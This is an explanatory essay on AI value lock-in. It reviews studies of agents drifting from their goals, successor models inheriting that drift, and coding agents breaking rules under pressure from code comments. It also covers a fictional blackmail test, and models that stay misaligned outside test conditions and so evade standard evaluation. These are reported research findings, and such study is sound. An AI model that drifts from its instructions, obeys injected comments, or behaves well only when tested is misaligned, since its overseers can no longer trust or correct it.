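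When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. More emphatic instructions reduced drift substantially. Every model drifted to some degree, but the best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra software, kept its goal almost perfectly in the hardest test for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

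*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation with more explicit instructions. Seven newer model versions showed essentially no drift over 30 rounds of trading, but GPT-4o mini, which both studies tested, still drifted.

Then the researchers asked newer models to take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Many of them continued its mistakes, sometimes even when they had correctly identified the goal. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across these tests. This suggests a risk in having fresh copies supervise experienced ones, because the supervisor has to read about what the experienced copy did. The evidence is indirect, since the models were continuing the work and nobody had asked them to look for faults.

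Values that a model learned in training can also override its instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and 12 tasks, with comments in the code that urged them to break the rule. In one test, the rule favoured speed over a security check. GPT-5 mini obeyed it at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in every run. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, the model rarely broke the rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed both rules almost perfectly.

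A ruler who wanted an AI system to serve unusual values would therefore do better to train it on those values than to write them into its instructions. The drift in these experiments also came from what the models had read during the task, so a reset would erase it, but would not erase a change made by further training.

### Do values survive further training?

Researchers have found that training on one subject can leave values learned earlier intact. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small language models from scratch. About 1% of one model's training text consisted of stories and articles about AI behaving well. All the models then received the same training to make them helpful and safe. In the test with the best results, the model trained on the stories and articles chose the misaligned option in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for a model trained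 on ordinary text.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Claude. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about admirable AI, cut the rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%. In the paper's experiments, improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning.

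How much later training weakens a value depends partly on the subject of that training. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, started with a model that had learned compassion for animals and scored 60.2% on a test of it. The model scored 35.7% after further training on examples of general helpfulness, but 65.2% after training on computer code instead, which was not significantly different from its starting score. The main test had only 30 questions, but the gap between the two kinds of training also appeared in other languages. Helpfulness training did more damage, probably because it gave the model new habits for the same sort of conversation.

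The order of training matters too. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that models expressed while learning to follow instructions and then while learning which answers people prefer. In one model, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points in the first stage, mostly within the first tenth of the training. The second stage usually changed opinions less, apparently because the preferred and rejected answers in its examples expressed almost the same values, though one training method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. When the preferred answers did express different values, the model's opinions shifted toward those values.

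Values are harder to preserve when later training directly opposes them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found that a model taught a set of principles still learns to break them if later training rewards doing so, though it may learn more slowly.

Trained values thus seem fairly robust against accidents but not against whoever controls the next round of training. This helps a ruler install new values but makes old ones harder to protect. The ruler could stop training the AI, but it would then have to learn everything new from what it read on the job, and agents have inherited drift from one another that way. Replacing it with a better model would also be risky, because a new model can pick up traits from an older model's writing even when that writing never mentions them.

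Tests might not reveal a change in an AI's values. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models learned bad behaviour from insecure computer code. After corrective training, they behaved badly less often in standard tests, but the bad behaviour persisted when the instructions mentioned coding. An institution that relied on standard tests could therefore mistake an AI that was loyal only under test conditions for one that was always loyal.

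All this evidence comes from existing models, whose makers designed them to be useful and didn't try to make their values last for centuries, so it doesn't show that stable AI is impossible. But storing a model perfectly solves only a small part of the problem, because the same model can behave differently depending on its input.

### Rulers, treaties, enclaves and equilibria

Arguments for lock-in describe at least four different outcomes: a takeover by one power, competition that settles on the fittest values, treaties, and closed communities. Hanson complains that MacAskill's book mixes up the first two.

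A single ruler would narrow the range of values most. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind, or training an AI to imitate it, and filling the army, the police and the Politburo with the copies. Such a regime might need little surveillance, since it could design citizens who supported it. MacAskill thinks that people who seize power are unusually likely to be cruel or narcissistic, and that a dictator who never has to answer critics has little reason to rethink anything. Until AI takes over enforcement, the regime's main weakness is that the ruler could have a change of mind and alter everything.

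Under a treaty, several powers would choose the locked-in values together. Two countries could build armies and police forces of AI systems that were loyal to their agreement and would refuse any order to break it. The values could be as narrow as a ban on certain weapons or as broad as a full compromise between two ideologies. Each side would have to verify that the other's AI had no hidden loyalties, so misbehaviour that appears only under special conditions is a more serious problem for a treaty than for a ruler who builds every system.

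If many closed communities used AI to keep out unwelcome ideas, each could preserve different values, and the world would stay varied. Whether this counts as global value lock-in depends on how many possibilities it rules out. Values that no community held at the start would have little chance of gaining power later. On Earth, the communities would need a government that protected them from one another. In space, they could be safe without one if defence were easier than attack, and groups that travelled far enough apart could no longer coordinate.

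Competition between value systems could become stable without anyone intending it. Once no major inventions were left to make, the conditions that decide which values succeed might stop changing. One value system might then win everywhere, or several might settle into a lasting mixture. If strategy-stealing worked perfectly, each value system would keep roughly the share of power it already had.

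But a reader of MacAskill's summary suggests that if several undying institutions with conflicting values kept fighting, natural selection would continue among them, leaving the future no more settled than evolution on Earth. This seems right if attack is easier than defence, or if each strategy loses to some other, as in rock-paper-scissors. Every institution could then preserve its own values perfectly while the balance of power kept changing.

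## Could moral reflection or regulation override selection?

Competition between values would matter less if people came to agree about what is good, because whoever won power would use it in much the same way. AI might help people agree by correcting factual mistakes and finding better moral arguments. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue against relying on such agreement, though they report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is best and doing it.

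### Would better-informed people agree?

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these things are useful for almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both pay for hospitals. If technology could give each of them exactly what they wanted, they would choose different things. The first might create minds in constant bliss with hardly any desires, which the second might consider nearly worthless.

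Some agreement also comes from pressure. The US government pushed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, and the church did so in 1890, when its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Past moral progress is weak evidence too that moral reflection could override selection. People who grew up with modern values will naturally see a trend towards those values as progress. Much of the progress came from groups that campaigned for themselves, which animals cannot do. Factory farms did not exist in 1900 and now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year. Digital minds might not campaign for themselves either, if their makers designed them to enjoy servitude.

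AI advisers could settle many disputes that rest on mistakes about facts or logic. But politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their aims, not whether to change those aims. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect most people to use AI advisers the same way. Someone may buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspect that, after years of ethical reflection, they would spend the money on strangers instead.

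Even people who wanted to follow their own best reflection could reach very different moral views. They could differ, for example, in how much they trust their first intuitions and how much they value a simple theory, and their views could move further apart the more they reflected. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so people may agree now only because they haven't reflected enough to diverge.

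Whether moral reflection would lead people to the same view depends a lot on whether moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. If they do, people with good advice are more likely to discover them, but the truth might be so strange that few people would act on it. If they don't, nothing obvious would bring different people to the same view. Two people who both wanted to create as much pleasure as possible would still have to agree on which of a vast range of possible experiences was best, and on what kind of mind would produce it most efficiently.

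This argument relies on an earlier claim by Moorhouse and MacAskill that only a narrow range of futures would be anywhere near as good as possible. If many different futures were nearly as good as the best one, rough agreement would be enough.

The evidence so far is discouraging for the idea that people might become more generous as they get richer and run out of things to buy for themselves. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

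### Are countries' values converging?

Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) tested whether national values have become more alike. They chose 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven rounds of the World Values Survey, which 406,185 people in 76 countries answered between 1981 and 2022. For each question, they measured how widely the countries' average answers were spread.

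The averages moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia, and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Between the first and latest surveys, the share of people who listed obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Most of the divergence was between rich Western countries and other countries.

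Growing rich did not have the same effect everywhere. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

Values can move in a common direction while also moving apart, which may help explain why people disagree about whether the world is converging. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 norms, also reports a shared trend alongside lasting differences between societies.

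Across all 40 questions, the average trend towards divergence was small, and it slowed over time. Among 33 countries with data for three successive decades, values diverged between the 1990s and the 2000s but did not diverge further in the 2010s. Neighbouring countries also became more alike, so the world may be forming regional blocs.

These results count against the idea that trade, television and rising incomes will bring everyone to the same values. They are weaker evidence against Robin Hanson's claim that a single elite culture now spans the world, because a small elite has little effect on a national average. The survey recorded what people thought when an interviewer asked, so it also can't show what they would believe after long reflection with expert help.

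### Trading instead of agreeing

People who never agree might still each get most of what they want by trading. Tomasik (2013) argued in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals with different values may do better on average by compromising than by fighting for everything. Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade is the most likely route to a very good future. In one of their examples, most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want.

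Trade can also help a value system that has done badly in competition. Suppose one group cares only about bliss and owns 90% of all resources, while another cares only about wisdom and owns 10%. Societies that are both blissful and wise produce 80% as much of each, per unit of resources, as societies that aim at only one. Without a deal, the bliss group achieves 90% of what it could with all the resources, and the wisdom group achieves 10%. If they agree to put 40% of all resources into societies that are both blissful and wise, and the other 60% into bliss alone, the bliss group achieves 92% and the wisdom group 32%.

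Such deals need goals that can be combined. If two groups each want everyone to worship their own god, they gain nothing from a shared society, although either might trade easily with a group that cares about forests. Trade is also especially hard between people who always want more resources, because neither side has anything to spare. Selection may favour these people in a fast-growing economy. Power-maximisers are the worst trading partners, since they would presumably accept only deals that helped them grow.

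Threats could turn bargaining into a source of harm. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob pays her. Bob is then worse off whether or not he pays. AI may make unbreakable contracts possible, which would help honest traders but might also let Alice commit herself to the threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats.

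A deal also has to include the people whose values matter. If a few people hold all the power, many value systems will have no one to represent them. Majority rule can fail too, because a majority may ban something it mildly dislikes but a minority treasures.

MacAskill used to think that the future, if humanity survives, would on average be less than 1% as good as it could be. Arguments like these have raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

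### Time to think

MacAskill's best-known proposal for improving those odds is the long reflection. In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he describes a world that has reduced the risk of extinction almost to zero. Perhaps ten billion people would then spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable before anyone settled the stars. AI systems would offer arguments, and perhaps new experiences, while people made the judgements, at least at first. If people could not resolve some disagreements, they could divide up the universe and trade.

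If civilisation lasts a billion years, a long reflection of ten thousand years would take up only 0.001% of that time, so little would be lost by the delay. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) treats the long reflection as one version of "viatopia", a state from which society can steer towards a near-best future without having chosen one in advance.

Not everyone would wait, so a long reflection that nobody enforced would select for people who didn't take part. Suppose a group with a millionth of the world's resources ignores the debate and grows 1% a year faster than everyone else. It would own half of the world's resources after about 1,400 years, with most of the 10,000-year reflection still to go.

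The philosopher Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, thinks that if careful, open-minded altruists end up in charge of the future, the world will already have avoided most of the outcomes he fears. He worries more that events will pass a point of no return before such people have control, and a plan for what they should do afterwards does not help prevent that.

### Limits on competition

MacAskill accepts that some limits on competition are necessary. In passages from *What We Owe the Future* that Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, MacAskill writes that if governments simply left cultures to compete, the ideologies that produced the most military power would suppress the others. He suggests international norms or laws to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market. He also wants free speech and more political experiments,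 so that better ideas can spread by persuasion.

With advanced AI, a small country could become dominant by owning computers, so a population limit would have to cover digital minds or computing power. A population limit would also fail to constrain value systems that spread across many countries, as the large religions do.

MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox" in which people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent someone from locking in far more. For example, a guarantee of free speech protects people's ability to change their minds later only if the next government can't repeal it.

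Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar position because he worries about power-maximisers. Since they have no reason to sign treaties, everyone else would have to stop them from existing or growing too strong, perhaps by banning their creation or limiting space settlement, reproduction, military power or technological progress. He thinks the best futures probably require a lot of this, though he compares it to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

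He first questions whether it is possible. The controllers would need great foresight, and would have to prevent conflict and bad value drift among themselves without stopping all growth and learning. Selection also happens at many levels. Inside the regulator, for instance, officials who enjoyed power might rise faster than those who didn't.

Even if control is possible, people may not get the version they hoped for. Carlsmith lists worse versions, including totalitarian rule, stagnation, incompetence, a uniform world culture, and control that keeps out anyone better, as guilds and monopolies do. He would weigh these against the harm unlimited competition might do.

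After one talk, an audience member suggested permitting every value system except power-maximising ones. This is appealing because it allows nearly everything people care about. But another audience member pointed out that the first power-maximisers will pursue power only partially. A regulator would have to decide how much love of money or territory is too much, and a rule vague enough to catch these early cases could also catch the regulator's political opponents.

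### Could the regulator cause the lock-in?

Hanson warns that institutions strong enough to limit competition could themselves lock in values, partly because he guesses that values would become uniform much faster if people gave a central organisation, or a worldwide mob, the power to regulate competition. He agrees that competition might also make values uniform in the long run. He suspects that many people support such regulation because they believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose.

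Hanson (2021) applies this to MacAskill's proposal in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. He argues that ordinary choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. In excerpts published in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he says that preventing such changes for centuries would take far more control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and would amount to world government. He adds that people would get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal, and that if ending the reflection required broad agreement, a small group could keep it going forever.

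One commenter on those excerpts replies that a long reflection could allow changes that are hard to reverse and forbid only those that are irreversible even in principle. The objection in another comment is that almost anything short of extinction might be reversible with enough effort. Launching a probe to another galaxy at nearly the speed of light does seem clearly irreversible, though, because nothing sent later can catch it. Banning such launches would leave people free to change almost everything else about their lives.

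Narrow rules like this might not need a world government, since rival powers could have AI systems enforce a treaty. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, call such systems "treaty bots" and suggest guarding against hidden loyalties by having the party with less technical skill design the system and the more skilled party inspect it. This fails if the less skilled party can't build a good enough system.

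MacAskill also has some answer to Hanson. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he says that eliminating the risk of lock-in would be better than locking in open-minded values. *Better Futures* lists "explicitly temporary commitments" as one way to keep options open.

Expiry dates could help a great deal, but only if the regulator doesn't control its own renewal. Suppose it needs approval every 20 years. With a 90% chance of approval at each vote, it has a 59% chance of surviving the first five votes (100 years) and a 7% chance of surviving 25 (500 years). If it can raise the chance of approval to 99.9% by controlling what voters hear, it has a 98% chance of surviving all 25.

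Hanson's guess about speed also depends on how values compete. A regulator could easily make the world uniform sooner than selection would if values compete through births, but selection might need only a few years if they compete through copying. In that case, Bostrom and Shulman warn, unregulated evolution would override the wishes of governments and voters in favour of "whatever is most reproductively fit in the very short run".

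His objection is therefore strongest against a body with general power to limit competition, such as one that could enforce a complete long reflection. It is weaker against a few narrow prohibitions, particularly if several powers enforce them together and none can extend them alone. But narrow rules may not stop a gradual shift towards power-maximising values, the case that worries Carlsmith most.

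### Who votes when minds can be copied?

Voting illustrates how hard it is to limit selection without locking in the status quo. If every mind has a vote, whoever makes the most minds eventually wins elections. A high-fertility human group usually needs a century or more to become a majority. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that digital minds could become an enormous majority well within a human lifetime, and would then control property law and welfare payments, including the payments humans live on.

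Buying an election could be cheap. If a digital mind costs $1 an hour to run, a party could add 100 million voters for all of election day for $2.4 billion. A rule that voters must have existed for at least a year would raise the cost to $876 billion, but the minds could work during that year and pay much of that themselves.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who copies themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. Suppose 90 voters never copy themselves, and ten voters with different values make 99 copies each. With one vote per mind, the ten and their copies have 92% of the votes. If the copies share the original's vote, the group has 10%, the same as before the copying.

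Sharing one vote among copies removes the political reward for copying, but it also fixes the total voting weight of each line of descent. The rule looks odd when applied to children. If two parents passed on their two votes, an only child would have two votes and each of six siblings would have a third of one. Shulman and Bostrom test such rules by asking whether people would accept them for humans with the same abilities. People would probably accept vote-sharing for exact duplicates, but it is harder to defend for a new digital mind that thinks for itself, because such a mind is more like a child than a copy.

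Another option is to give votes only to people alive on a certain date, which is roughly what Buck Shlegeris thinks might happen. If those people stopped ageing, they would govern by their values for as long as they held them, however many other minds came to exist. If they kept ageing, the electorate would shrink until a few very old people governed everyone else.

A society could instead keep one vote per mind and control how many minds anyone creates. Shulman and Bostrom mention quotas, or requiring creators to post a bond large enough to support the new mind. A bond would favour the rich. With quotas, whoever issued the permits would be choosing future voters, so a government could license mostly minds likely to support it.

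### A small share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom think humans and digital minds could both do very well if they settled the division of resources early. They compare three policies: humans get everything, digital minds get everything, or digital minds get 99.99% and humans 0.01%. They assume some digital minds could turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans can. For someone who wants the most total well-being, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. It may also be more than 90% as good for humans as owning everything, because the economy would be much larger than today's.

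Moorhouse and MacAskill have the same sort of trade in mind. Such a trade would be hard to enforce, because once digital minds hold nearly all the votes and power, they could take the last 0.01%. As a safeguard, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to keep the arrangement and will design their successors to want the same.

Those minds would vote freely, but their designers would already have decided their vote on this question. Many people would object to engineering a child's genes to guarantee support for the existing order, even though parents already try to shape their children's values. The safeguard also conflicts with the later paper by Bostrom and Shulman, who advise against making many permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them. Designers could reduce the conflict by making the new minds loyal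 only to the humans' small share and letting them form their own views about everything else.
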